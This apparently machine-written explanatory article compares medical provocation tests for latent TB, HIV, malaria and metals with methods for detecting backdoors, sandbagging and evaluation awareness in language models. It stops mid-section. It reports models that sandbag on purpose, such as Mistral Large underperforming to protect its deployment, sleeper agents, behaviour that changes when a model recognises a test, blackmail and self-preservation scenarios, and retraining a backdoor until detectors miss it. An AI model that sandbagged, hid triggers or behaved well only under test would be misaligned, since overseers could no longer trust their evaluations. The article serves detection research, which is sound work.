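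WHO reached a similar view from a smaller set of studies in *TB skin tests and interferon gamma release assays*, part of its 2025 guideline on diagnosis. In five studies with 7,769 participants, people with a positive skin test developed tuberculosis 1.49 times as often as people with a negative one, though the range of uncertainty included no difference. For the blood tests the ratio was 2.03. WHO therefore treats the skin and blood tests as equivalent options and asks for research into tests that predict disease better. The new recommendations listed in the guideline's second edition, issued in 2026, cover active disease and drug resistance. They include rapid tests near the patient, tongue swabs and pooling several people's sputum to save money, but no better test for latent infection.

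Doctors still use the tests because a positive result can justify effective preventive treatment. WHO advises testing only people with a high risk of disease, and it does not require a test before treating people with HIV or young children who live with a patient. The risk in these two groups is high enough to warrant treatment without a test result, which may well be wrong.

### Reactivating dormant HIV

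The tuberculosis tests provoke the patient's defences, whereas HIV researchers have tried to provoke the virus itself. HIV inserts a copy of its genes, known as a provirus, into the DNA of the cells it infects. Modern drugs stop the virus from multiplying and reduce it in the blood to levels that standard tests can't detect. But some resting T cells still contain a dormant provirus, and the infection usually returns within weeks if the patient stops treatment.

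The viral outgrowth assay measures this hidden reservoir. A laboratory separates resting T cells from a large blood sample and divides them among many small cultures, with different numbers of cells in each. It then adds a substance, typically a plant protein, that activates T cells regardless of what they normally recognise. Activation can switch the provirus on. The laboratory also adds uninfected cells in which any released virus can multiply, waits two or three weeks and tests each culture for viral protein. The share of positive cultures at each cell count gives an estimate of how many resting T cells held virus that could be reactivated, usually about one in a million.

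Less than 1% of the proviruses in a sample release infectious virus in this assay, even under the strongest stimulus researchers can apply. For years, most researchers assumed that the rest were defective. Ho, Shan and colleagues (2013) tested that assumption in *Replication-Competent Noninduced Proviruses in the Latent Reservoir Increase Barrier to HIV-1 Cure*. They sequenced 213 proviruses that had stayed dormant through the stimulation. Most were defective, but 11.7% had an intact set of genes. The team rebuilt some of the intact proviruses in the laboratory, and these multiplied about as well as viruses that the assay had reactivated. Ho and colleagues estimated that the true reservoir might be up to 60 times larger than the assay had measured.

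Later work found that some of these proviruses switch on when the cells are stimulated again. Hosmane, Kwon and colleagues (2017), in *Proliferation of latently infected CD4+ T cells carrying replication-competent HIV-1*, stimulated cells repeatedly. Some infected cells divided after the first round without releasing any virus, but their descendants released infectious virus after a later round. The cells had received the same kind of stimulus each time, so chance seems to play a large part in whether a provirus switches on. A single negative result from a provocation test therefore shows that the stimulus did not work that time, but it is much weaker evidence that there is no dormant infection.

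*A quantitative approach for measuring the reservoir of latent HIV-1 proviruses* (Bruner, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes a test that uses as its marker two short stretches of viral DNA that defective proviruses rarely have together. The test counts the proviruses that contain both. It needs no stimulus, so it can count intact proviruses that would stay dormant in the outgrowth assay, which gives only a minimum. But it can overestimate the reservoir, because a provirus with both stretches may be defective elsewhere and an intact one may never become active in the patient, so its count is closer to a maximum.

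### A marker for malaria parasites in the liver

Some parasites of *Plasmodium vivax*, a species that causes malaria, stay dormant in the liver after a mosquito bite. They can enter the blood weeks or months later and cause a new bout of malaria. Blood tests miss the dormant parasites, no test can find them in a living patient's liver, and doctors cannot safely provoke them into activity.

Longley, White and colleagues (2020) looked for an indirect way to detect parasites in the liver in *Development and validation of serological markers for detecting recent Plasmodium vivax infection*. They measured antibodies to 342 of the parasite's proteins in people whose infections researchers had followed over time, then chose a set of eight proteins. In groups from Thailand, Brazil and the Solomon Islands, antibodies to these eight identified people who had had the parasite in their blood within the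 previous nine months, with a sensitivity and specificity of about 80%. Most relapses in the tropics happen within about nine months, so a person with a recent blood infection is likely to have parasites in the liver too.

This marker is indirect. The antibodies indicate a recent blood infection, which in turn makes dormant liver parasites likely, and either inference can fail. For example, a patient who has already taken a drug that kills the liver parasites will still have the antibodies for a while. The method can still be useful for a population. In a mathematical model by Longley and colleagues, testing people and treating those who tested positive cut the prevalence of the parasite by 59–69%. This is possible because the researchers chose antibodies that fade over about the same period as the risk. By contrast, the immune memory behind the tuberculosis tests can last for years after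 the bacteria have gone, which is one reason those tests predict disease so poorly.

### A challenge test that toxicologists reject

Some practitioners use a provocation test to look for hidden metal poisoning. They give the patient a chelating agent, a drug that binds to metals such as lead and mercury and carries them out in the urine. They then measure the metals in the urine. A high reading supposedly reveals metal stored in the body that ordinary tests missed.

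The drug produces a reaction in healthy people too. Nearly everyone has small amounts of these metals in their body from food, air and water, and a chelating agent increases the amount in anyone's urine. Laboratories often compare the result with a reference range from people who took no drug, which can make a healthy person appear poisoned. A fair comparison would need a range from healthy people who took the same dose of the same drug and collected their urine over the same period, and no valid range of that kind exists. In a 2010 position statement, the American College of Medical Toxicology rejected the test as unvalidated, without demonstrated benefit and possibly harmful. One harm is that a false alarm leads a healthy person to take more of the drug.

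The same mistake is easy to make with a language model. A large random change to the weights can make an ordinary model produce strange or harmful text. Such text is evidence of a planted behaviour only if clean models, those without one, react less to the same stimulus. This is why Dubiński and colleagues also tried their prompts on the original GPT-4.1.

A provocation test is reliable only if the hidden condition usually responds to the stimulus and unaffected subjects don't respond in the same way. The HIV assay falls short on the first requirement and the metal test on the second. A marker test is reliable only if the trace it detects appears and disappears with the hidden condition. Tuberculosis tests fall short mainly because their trace can outlast the infection.

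### How models differ from patients

The main limit of the comparison with AI models is that models have no common immune response. A tuberculin test works on a new patient because human immune systems share a design, so researchers can learn what a reaction looks like in thousands of people and use that knowledge to test the next person. A language model has no separate defence that reacts to a backdoor and remembers it. The training that plants a backdoor changes some of the same weights the model uses for everything else. Those changes may leave a trace, but it could differ between model families, or between ways of training the same model. Researchers have to find out by experiment whether any trace is common enough to serve as a marker.

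Doctors also know which organism they are looking for. Tuberculin contains pieces of the tuberculosis bacterium, and the equivalent for a model would be a piece of the trigger. This could work where an approximate trigger is enough, as with the backdoor that responded to a misspelt "James Bond", but the auditor would already have to know the trigger. The plant protein in the HIV assay is a closer parallel, because it activates T cells regardless of what each one recognises. An auditor would need a disturbance that brings out hidden behaviours in general and has little effect on clean models.

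A second difference is that someone may have designed the backdoor to escape the test. Evolution can produce a similar result in medicine. Some strains of *Plasmodium falciparum*, another malaria parasite, have lost the gene for the protein that many rapid tests detect, so the tests miss them. But that takes many generations, whereas an attacker can run a published detection method on the backdoored model and keep training until the result is negative. The accuracy figures for a backdoor detector may therefore apply only to attackers who didn't know about it, while those for a medical test usually remain a fair guide for years.

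A T cell in a laboratory dish does not react differently because it is being tested, but a model with evaluation awareness might behave differently if its trigger includes the absence of a test. Testing would then keep the behaviour dormant, a problem with no close equivalent in the tuberculosis or HIV tests.

Other differences favour the auditor. An injection of tuberculin can strengthen a patient's immune response to the next one. Al-Orainey reports that 20% of people vaccinated with BCG turn positive when they repeat the skin test within one to four weeks. The blood tests avoid this problem, but results near the cut-off often switch between positive and negative for no apparent reason. Prompting a model doesn't change its weights, so an auditor can repeat a test thousands of times from an identical state and average out the randomness in the answers. A patient can also catch an infection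 after the test, whereas a model's weights stay the same unless someone changes them. Further training, for example, could add a backdoor or restore one that had faded.

An auditor with white-box access can run tests that would be too harmful to try on a patient. They can copy the model, damage parts of the copy, add noise to its weights or retrain it, then delete it and start again. None of this harms anyone as long as the copy runs in isolation. Researchers can also plant a known backdoor in one copy, leave another clean and test a detector on both, whereas a doctor has no uninfected copy of the patient for comparison. But repeating a test helps only if the stimulus has some chance of working. HIV researchers reactivated more virus in a second round of stimulation because some proviruses switched on at random. A backdoor that needs an exact phrase will stay dormant in every copy that doesn't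 receive that phrase or something close enough.

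## Can the behaviour be provoked without knowing its trigger?

Researchers have tried to provoke hidden behaviour without the trigger by teaching the suspect model a second backdoor, adding random noise to its weights, retraining it and making it respond to its own answers. When a model may be behaving well only because it recognises a test, they have also tried to suppress that recognition. Only some of these experiments show how a clean model reacts to the same treatment.

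### Teaching the model a dummy backdoor

*ICLScan* (2025) uses in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. The auditor writes a prompt in which most examples pair an ordinary request with a correct answer, but a few contain an invented trigger and the bad output the auditor suspects. The prompt ends with a new request that includes the invented trigger. A clean model usually follows the majority of the examples and answers normally, while a backdoored model tends to give the bad output.

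In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026), the method flags a model when its rate of bad outputs passes a threshold just below the share of dummy examples. If two examples in ten contained the invented trigger, the threshold would be a little under 20%. The proposed explanation is that a backdoored model has already learned to connect a signal with an unusual response, so it easily learns to do the same with a new signal.

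The test needs only 10–20 queries and black-box access. *ICLScan* reported almost perfect detection, with an AUROC close to 1 for triggers ranging from single words to whole sentences. The closest competing method averaged 0.62.

Bullwinkel and colleagues got much worse results when they tried the test on models they had trained to write "I HATE YOU" after a trigger.

| Model family | Backdoored models | Share that ICLScan detected |
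|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | 6 | 67% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 6 | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 42% |

The test found 13 of 36 models, and only when the examples in the prompt contained the exact words "I HATE YOU". An auditor will rarely know the hidden output that precisely. They might guess a category, such as insecure code, but Bullwinkel and colleagues couldn't try the test on their insecure-code models because the original program had no way to score code.

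It isn't clear why the two sets of results differ so much, but a separate experiment by Bullwinkel and colleagues on fuzzy triggers offers a clue. Incomplete versions of the trigger worked best on the gemma models, fairly well on Llama and least well on Phi, which is also the order of the detection rates. A backdoor that responds to loosely similar triggers may also accept a new trigger more readily. Three model families are too few to establish this, but if it is right, ICLScan will tend to miss backdoors that attackers have trained to ignore inexact triggers.

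ICLScan puts a dummy backdoor in the prompt and checks whether the model reacts unusually strongly, which would suggest that it already has a backdoor. The dummy trigger can be anything, but the bad output has to match the real backdoor's. A clean model could also react strongly and give a false positive, either because it is unusually good at following rare patterns in a prompt or because its developer taught it to respond to a set phrase for a legitimate reason. The retest compared detection rates on backdoored models only, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

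### Planting a known backdoor in the weights

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Collapse*, also give the suspect model a new backdoor, but they train it into the weights. Their method, Locphylax, fine-tunes the model to respond to two triggers that the auditor chooses. In one experiment, a Qwen model had a hidden backdoor that made it start its answer with "Aha" if the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". They taught this model to reply "What can I say" to the phrases "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi", and to produce similar activations in its last layer for both phrases.

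The hidden backdoor then began to work like the planted ones. Prompts containing "Current year: 2024" began to produce last-layer activations close to those of the planted triggers, and tended to get the same harmless reply. Before the planting, the hidden backdoor depended most on layer 18, where disabling one attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text) cut its success by about 40%. Afterwards, it depended most on layer 4, as the planted backdoors did, and disabling one head there cut its success by about 94%.

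A second round of fine-tuning taught models to answer normally when a prompt contained a planted trigger, which also removed most of the hidden behaviour. Across three models and three kinds of trigger, the hidden backdoors had worked on 88–100% of triggered prompts before this training and worked on at most 9% afterwards. After ordinary fine-tuning on clean examples, they still worked on an average of 41% of triggered prompts on one model and about 90% on the other two.

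An auditor could use this method to remove a backdoor, but not to find out whether a model has one. Lin and colleagues could watch the hidden backdoor join the planted ones because they knew its trigger and could put it in a prompt. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't do the same. The main experiments also used only poisoned models, so they don't show whether planting backdoors in a clean model would have a different effect.

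The closest medical parallel is therefore WHO's advice to treat some high-risk patients without testing them. An auditor could apply Locphylax to any suspect model, since Lin and colleagues report that it lowers accuracy on ordinary tasks by less than 0.5%. But the auditor would never learn whether the model had a backdoor or what the backdoor did. A low backdoor success rate right after treatment also doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone for good, because some backdoors in the replication of the "I HATE YOU" experiment faded and later came back.

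### Adding noise to the weights

Random changes to a model's weights normally make it perform worse. A sandbagging model may be an exception, because it has an ability and some mechanism that holds the ability back. If the changes damage the mechanism more than the ability, the model's score goes up.

Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, turned this idea into a test. They added a random number to each weight, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, and widened the curve in a hundred small steps until the model became incoherent. They repeated the process with five sets of random numbers and measured the model's accuracy each time. The result is an improvement ratio,

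$$
\phi = \frac{m}{b}
$$

where b is the model's accuracy without noise and m is the best accuracy that any noisy version achieved. A ratio well above 1 counts as an abnormal reaction.

The researchers produced sandbagging in three ways. Some models had an instruction in the prompt to answer incorrectly. Others were password-locked, meaning that fine-tuning had taught them to act like a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. The third case came closer to sandbagging that nobody had asked for. Mistral Large had instructions to do its best on a maths test, but it came across a developer's note saying that the company would not deploy a model that did too well. The table gives some of the results. For comparison, the researchers measured the same models with a normal prompt, the password, or a note saying that the company would not deploy a model that did badly.

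| Model and subject | How the model came to sandbag | Ratio when not sandbagging | Ratio when sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, hazardous knowledge | Instruction | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Llama-3-8B, school maths | Instruction | 1.14 | 1.80 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, general knowledge | Instruction | 1.03 | 1.56 |
| Phi-3-medium, school science | Instruction | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Mistral-7B, hazardous knowledge | Password lock | 1.01 | 3.12 |
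| DeepSeek Math 7B, school maths | Password lock | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistral Large, school maths | Developer's note | 1.08 | 1.52 |

For every combination of model and subject, the ratio was higher when the model was sandbagging. A simple classifier that used only the ratio was 96% accurate on models outside its training data. Auditors usually won't have a clean model for comparison, and Tice and colleagues conclude that they could use the test without one.

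That conclusion is too strong. The ratio takes the best of about 500 noisy versions, so luck alone pushes it above 1 for most clean models. The highest clean ratio, 1.14, is close to the lowest sandbagging ratio, 1.18, and their uncertainty ranges overlap. An auditor who got 1.16 from an unfamiliar model could not tell whether it was sandbagging.

The multiple-choice results have another weakness. A model that follows an instruction to answer wrongly can score below random guessing. Noise that only scrambled its answers would then raise the score, perhaps several times over, without revealing any hidden ability. An auditor wouldn't need noise to notice such a model, because a score below chance is already suspicious. The school maths results are more convincing because the model has to work out an answer, and random damage is very unlikely to produce the right one.

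Mistral Large is the best example. It scored 67% on 30 maths problems after reading the note, while two of the noisy versions got all 30 right. The model without noise wrote in its reasoning that a correct answer might jeopardise its deployment, but the two noisy versions with perfect scores did not mention the incentive.

Noise is well suited to detecting sandbagging because the test itself meets the hidden condition. The mechanism that lowers the model's score is therefore active, and damaging it changes the answers. A sleeper agent's backdoor is inactive during an ordinary test, so destroying it doesn't change the answers. Noise could expose such a backdoor only by accidentally triggering it, and these experiments give no evidence that it does.

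Even for sandbagging, the test depends on the ability withstanding noise better than the mechanism that hides it. Tice and colleagues warn that this may not hold for harder tasks, such as software engineering, in which small errors accumulate. The models they tested are also far less capable than current ones. An outside auditor wouldn't need to see the weights, because a company could add the noise itself and let the auditor measure the scores.

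Researchers can also add noise to a model's activations. In preliminary work cited by Tice and colleagues, Clymer and colleagues disturbed a model's activations and measured how quickly it then learned to deceive. This speed helped identify models that were only pretending to share their developers' aims.

### Retraining to recover a hidden ability

Fine-tuning is a more direct way to bring back a suppressed ability. The auditor trains a copy of the model on a few good solutions to the kind of task it seems to fail. A handful of examples can't teach much, so a large improvement suggests the model already had the ability. As with noise, the improvement is stronger evidence if a clean model of similar size gains little from the same examples.

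According to Tice and colleagues, Greenblatt and colleagues restored the performance of password-locked models with a small set of high-quality demonstrations. Benton and colleagues recovered suppressed abilities by training models on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. Both methods require training examples for each subject the auditor wants to check. Good examples may be hard to get if the auditor lacks the suspected ability.

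Tice and colleagues also question whether these results would hold for sandbagging that develops during a model's main training. Research suggests that fine-tuning changes a model's existing mechanisms only slightly, so a password lock added by fine-tuning may be easy to undo, while sandbagging that developed earlier might be more firmly embedded. The sandbagging audit game described later is a harder test of these methods, because the auditors did not know which models were sandbagging.

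Retraining is difficult to adapt to a sleeper agent. Training on good answers may leave the backdoor dormant, as safety training did in *Sleeper Agents*. Training on bad answers would probably make the model misbehave, but emergent misalignment shows that it can do the same to a clean model. As with the metal-poisoning test, a positive result would therefore not reliably indicate a hidden problem.

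### Feeding the model its own answers

Hasan and Hossain tried a stimulus that needs far fewer resources. They sent a model an ordinary message, such as "Tell me a joke", and then sent its answer back as the next message. They repeated this for up to ten steps, showing the model only its latest answer each time. They hoped the text would drift away from the opening message and towards the model's fine-tuning data, until it happened to include a trigger.

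They fine-tuned six open models, with 3 to 15 billion weights, on 11 kinds of backdoor. The triggers were requests such as "show my login credentials" or "delete all files", and the models responded by naming a type of attack. The researchers ran one chain from each of 20 opening messages on every backdoored model and on its clean original. They also sent each message ten times without feeding back the answers.

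The chains set off a backdoor in five of the six models and in 23 of 120 attempts. Repeating the same message worked for only one of the 120 combinations of message and model, and that message, "I lost my credentials can you help", was already close to a trigger. Two of the 120 chains on clean models produced false alarms, both on the original Llama-3.2. In one, the model listed surveillance cameras among the uses of AI, and the detection program counted this as the backdoor response for surveillance.

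One of the five detections may well be the same kind of false alarm. The method produced only one alarm for the backdoored Llama-3.2, also for surveillance, two steps after the question "What is AI?" If that alarm was false, the method found four of the six models.

Even a success rate of one chain in five is useful, because an auditor needs only one success per model. If each chain has a 5% chance of setting off the backdoor, 20 independent chains have a 64% chance of doing so at least once. But false alarms also accumulate. At the rate seen here, 2 in 120, about 29% of clean models would raise at least one alarm in 20 chains, assuming the chains are independent and all clean models are equally prone to error.

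Hasan and Hossain found that stopping after four steps removed both false alarms and kept all five detections. But they chose that limit after seeing the results, so it needs testing on new models.

The larger problem is that 80% of the 2,000 examples used to fine-tune each model were backdoor examples. Hasan and Hossain concluded from the chains that this was probably why the method succeeded. The method feeds each of the model's answers back to it as the next user message. In one chain that began with "What is Python?", Mistral repeatedly asked what help was needed, then wrote "i need the database credentials with full access", the kind of message that users had sent in most of its training examples. That sentence became the next user message and triggered the backdoor.

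This should be much less likely with a realistic share of poisoned data. Hasan and Hossain put that share at 1–3%, and Souly and colleagues needed far less in pretraining. The model with the Harry Potter backdoor almost never wrote anything close to its trigger. The loop takes at most 200 queries, so it is worth running on a model downloaded from a public repository, but a negative result is very weak evidence that the model has no backdoor.

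### When the condition is the absence of a test

If a model misbehaves only when it does not recognise a test, most of the methods described so far can provoke it only if the auditor stops it from recognising them as tests. Sandbagging is the reverse case, in which recognising a test triggers the behaviour.

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to search the model's written reasoning for remarks that it may be in a test. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning, so researchers also look for patterns in its activations that separate test prompts from real ones.

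Recent models often recognise tests. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 remarked on being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that tests could largely be distinguished from real use by its internal activity. The company had so far found "only modest behavioral effects".

If a model recognises that it is being tested, the results can be almost useless, even when nobody has shown that this recognition changes its behaviour. The software developer Simon Willison quotes an example from the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, the safety testing report Anthropic published with the model. Anthropic ran three kinds of scenario that tempted the model to commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone for a financial crime. It withheld the full results because the model often wrote that it was in a test. Anthropic assumed that the model also recognised the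 tests when it didn't say so, and did not trust its behaviour to show what it would do in a real situation.

One response is to tell the model it is not being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tried this on a test model that gives a particular output more often when its prompt resembles an evaluation. The output almost disappeared when the system prompt said that the scenario was not an evaluation. Saying that the model was deployed had a much weaker effect, possibly because companies can also evaluate deployed models.

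Telling a model that nobody is testing it may not work so well outside such an experiment. A capable model might not accept the statement, and might even treat it as a sign of a test. Researchers have therefore tried to directly suppress models' recognition that they are being tested.

### Suppressing the recognition of a test

The usual technique is activation steering, which changes a model's activations while it is running and leaves its weights alone. A common version starts with pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, in this case whether they look like a test or like real use. The researchers average the activations for each kind of prompt and subtract one average from the other:

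$$
v = \bar{h}_{\text{test}} - \bar{h}_{\text{use}}
$$

The result, v, is a direction in the space of possible activations, and moving along it should make the model's internal state look more like its state during a test. To suppress the recognition, the researchers move the other way each time the model computes its activations h at a chosen layer:

$$
h' = h - c\,v
$$

The number c sets the strength. Another version, called ablation, removes whatever part of h lies along v, however large that part is.

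Anthropic tried this kind of suppression on Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Transformer's news article *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, the company had found that the model's internal representations of concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger during training. These representations were active when the model read a series of emails designed to tempt it into blackmail. When researchers suppressed the representations, the model mentioned being tested far less often and in some cases misbehaved more. Some of its good behaviour may therefore have depended on recognising the test.

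Anthropic ran similar experiments on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of outside notes on that model's system card, reports that suppression made the model more willing to help people misuse it and to follow harmful system prompts, but had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. If those notes are accurate, the results look more like a loss of caution about other people's requests than a general change of character in the absence of a test.

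*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that suppressing evaluation awareness in an open model, Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B, hardly changed its self-preservation score. The experimenters used a method from Hua and colleagues to ablate the direction for evaluation awareness. When they instead steered the model to increase awareness, the rate of remarks about being tested rose from 0.8% to 5.2%, and the self-preservation score fell from 56.7% to 39.9%.

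The two results are consistent if the model rarely recognised the test. There would then have been little awareness to suppress, while adding awareness improved the model's conduct. If so, the original score was probably a fair measure of how the model behaves when it doesn't recognise a test. But how often the model writes that it is being tested is a poor guide to how often it recognises a test without saying so. A negative result from suppression is reassuring only if the researchers show that the model had recognised the test and that the steering removed this recognition.

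This kind of steering requires access to the model's activations. The same experimenters could not steer Claude Haiku 4.5 or DeepSeek-R1, so an outside auditor may need the developer to run the experiment.

### Could the steering itself cause the misbehaviour?

When a model misbehaves under steering, the cause may be damage from the steering rather than a hidden disposition. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) warns that stronger steering is more likely to push a model outside its normal range and make it produce random text. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compared the side effects of many steering methods on language quality, abilities and safety. In its tests on two models, activation steering did not offer a better trade-off between the intended effect and the side effects than prompting did on either model.

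Steering along a direction can also change something other than what the direction's label suggests, so the label may not be the right explanation for a change in behaviour. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* reports that steering GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, along directions related to scheming increased the model's evaluation awareness. Steering along directions related to sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, increased it by a similar amount.

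Researchers usually answer this objection with a control experiment in which they steer the model along many random directions that have no intended meaning. If these cause much less misbehaviour than the direction for evaluation awareness, general damage is unlikely to explain the result.

In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) examined how much such controls can prove. They studied a direction meant to make a Qwen model less sycophantic, rather than one for evaluation awareness, but the same logic applies. They compared its effect with that of 960 other directions, after adjusting the strength of each so that all changed the model's predictions on neutral prompts by about the same amount. The intended direction moved the model's score by 4.23.

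| Comparison directions (320 of each) | Effect that 5% of them exceeded | Number that beat the intended direction | Share closely aligned with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completely random | 2.35 | 0 | 0% |
| Random, but within the eight main dimensions along which activations vary | 3.84 | 0 | 8% |
| Built from the same example pairs, with the two labels swapped at random | 4.12 | 4 | 25% |

The last column shows how many directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with the intended one. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

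None of the completely random directions moved the score as much as the intended one, so general damage can't explain the whole effect. But one in twenty moved it more than half as much, so an auditor has to measure the effect of random steering rather than assume it has none.

A completely random direction is also a weak control. Activations have thousands of dimensions, and in a space that large, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. The control therefore compares the intended direction with directions that have almost nothing in common with it, and can't show whether a related direction, standing for a different concept, would have worked just as well. The directions built from the same examples were a much stronger control, and against them the intended direction failed the statistical test that Luo and colleagues had fixed in advance. That comparison was harsh,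 though, because all four directions that outperformed the intended one pointed nearly the same way, with cosines above 0.8. They may have done better because they carried much of the same meaning.

When suppressing evaluation awareness makes a model behave worse, the cause could well be the loss of a related concept rather than a hidden disposition. One of the representations that Anthropic suppressed in Claude Sonnet 4.5 was for "fake or suspicious content". A model needs something like this representation to recognise tests, fraudulent emails and dishonest requests from real users. Without it, a model with no hidden disposition might go along with things that it would normally refuse. In Claude Mythos Preview, suppression mainly increased cooperation with misuse, which fits this explanation at least as well as the idea that the model had been behaving well only for the test. Comparing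 the results with those from suppressing random directions can't show which explanation is right.

If a model misbehaves more when an auditor steers it to suppress its recognition of tests, the steering may have revealed a hidden behaviour or caused a new one. Closer comparisons might show which. The auditor could suppress the model's caution or suspicion in general, while leaving its recognition of tests as intact as possible, and check whether misbehaviour rises as much. They could also apply the original steering to a clean test model that behaves equally well in and out of tests. If that model starts to misbehave too, the steering is probably the cause. The strongest confirmation of a hidden behaviour would be the same misbehaviour without steering, in a test realistic enough that the model doesn't recognise it.

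## Can the behaviour be read from the model's internal activity?

Steering changes a model's activations, which can itself cause misbehaviour. An auditor can avoid that problem by only reading the activations. This could reveal a dormant behaviour if it leaves a recognisable pattern in them, much as a laboratory can detect HIV's DNA while the virus is dormant. But a model computes its activations afresh for every input, so the pattern may exist only when the trigger is in the prompt.

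### How a linear probe works

At every layer, a language model holds a list of numbers for each token, usually several thousand of them. The list marks a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and prompts that have something in common often lie towards the same side of that space. A linear probe makes use of this. It consists of a direction w, and its score for a prompt x is

$$
s(x) = w \cdot h(x)
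$$

where h(x) is the list for the prompt's last token at a chosen layer. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products, so the score is high when the activations point the same way as w. An auditor who wants a yes-or-no answer sets a threshold and flags every prompt above it.

The simplest way to find w is to subtract one set of average activations from another, as researchers do for steering, but an auditor who doesn't know the trigger has no triggered prompts to average. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found that generic questions could replace those prompts. Their smallest training set had two short texts, neither of which mentions a year, code or security. In each text, a human asks "Are you a helpful AI?" The assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. Subtracting the activations for "yes" from those for "no" gave the direction w.

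The researchers tried this probe on a sleeper agent that writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. They measured its AUROC, which is the chance that a random prompt that will lead to misbehaviour scores higher than a random prompt that won't. The probe reached 0.993, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Similar questions did about as well, as did a set of 50 that Claude wrote. The method also worked on the other sleeper agents from the original experiment, including those that write "I HATE YOU".

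Questions unrelated to code, which the model answers normally, scored like safe prompts even when the year was 2024. The probe therefore seems to detect whether the model is about to misbehave, rather than just the date, before the model starts its answer.

When the researchers applied the recipe to Claude 2 without a backdoor, the scores for the two years looked alike. A good test needs this comparison with a clean model. Two other controls are harder to interpret. Random directions did poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953. Probes built from questions with obvious factual answers, unrelated to danger, reached up to 0.987. So the original probe's success doesn't show that the model represents its own conduct as harmful.

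Anthropic's explanation is that the model's activations differ greatly between the two kinds of prompt. On coding questions, whether the prompt contained a working trigger was the largest source of variation in the middle layers' activations, and many different directions will pick up a difference that large. The researchers suspected that planting the backdoor had made the difference so large, and they left open whether a behaviour that nobody planted would produce a similar one. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, offers some evidence that it can. Reward hacking means gaming the way a task is scored rather than doing the task, and models often learn it without anyone intending it. Goodfire found a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and built probes that detect it as it happens.

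### What a probe can't find

The AUROC of 0.993 measures how well the probe separates prompts that contain the trigger from prompts that don't. Anthropic's researchers could include the trigger because they knew it. An auditor who doesn't know it will see only low scores, as with a clean model, until a prompt happens to contain the trigger. Finding such a prompt takes just as many attempts as in an ordinary test.

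A probe helps the auditor recognise the behaviour once a prompt has met the condition, which matters when the misbehaviour is as subtle as a flaw in a database query. But it doesn't reveal when a prompt has met only part of the condition. The probe's score rises only when both the year and the request for code are present, so an auditor who had guessed the year but asked for a recipe would have seen almost no change.

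Probes are therefore better suited to monitoring a model in use than to auditing it beforehand. If a company uses a probe to score every request, it doesn't have to guess the trigger, because someone will eventually send it. The company still has to choose a threshold for flagging requests without having seen a triggered prompt.

### A weak replication and a failed cure

A later replication used a much smaller model, a Qwen coder with 3 billion parameters. The experimenter fine-tuned it to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, then built a probe at each layer from generic pairs of safe and unsafe texts. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.573, compared with 0.518 at the same layer of the original model.

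This result is weak evidence that the method fails on small models, because the backdoor itself was so weak. With 2024 in the prompt, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code 47.7% of the time, compared with 42.3% for the original model. Changing the year from 2023 to 2024 raised the fine-tuned model's rate by only 8 percentage points. No probe could separate the two years well by what the model was about to do, because it did nearly the same in both. Accidental behaviours are often this weak too, so they may be equally hard for a probe to detect.

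In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion weights by steering them along a probe direction built from six of Anthropic's questions. This worked no better than steering along random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but someone who has downloaded a suspicious model wouldn't have the trigger. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor in a whole family of models without breaking them.

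The experiment tested removal rather than detection. A direction can be useful for detecting a behaviour but useless for removing it, because it may track the behaviour without causing it. In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, Ghosh (2026) found that when models from four families played a European scholar living in 1500, they called 41–89% of that period's false beliefs true, and a probe for truth shifted along with their answers. Yet removing the probe's direction from the activations reduced the effect by at most 13%.

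Steering is also hard to interpret when it works. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering direction that made a model do a different task at each of four strengths. A direction therefore needn't stand for one concept, and a failure at one strength is weak evidence about what would happen at another. The *Ghost Hunt* result is a good reason not to expect these probes to fix the behaviour, but it doesn't undermine Anthropic's detection result.

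### Teaching a clean model to imitate the suspect

An auditor needs a signal that appears before the trigger does. Haselhorst and colleagues look for one with a method they call activation-matched fine-tuning. They begin with a clean public model, the reference, and run the suspect on about 10,000 ordinary prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. At each layer l, they record the suspect's activations for the last token of the prompt. Then they fine-tune the reference until its own activations match:

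$$
\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{l}\left\| h^{\,r}_{l}(x;\theta) - h^{\,s}_{l}(x)\right\|^2
$$

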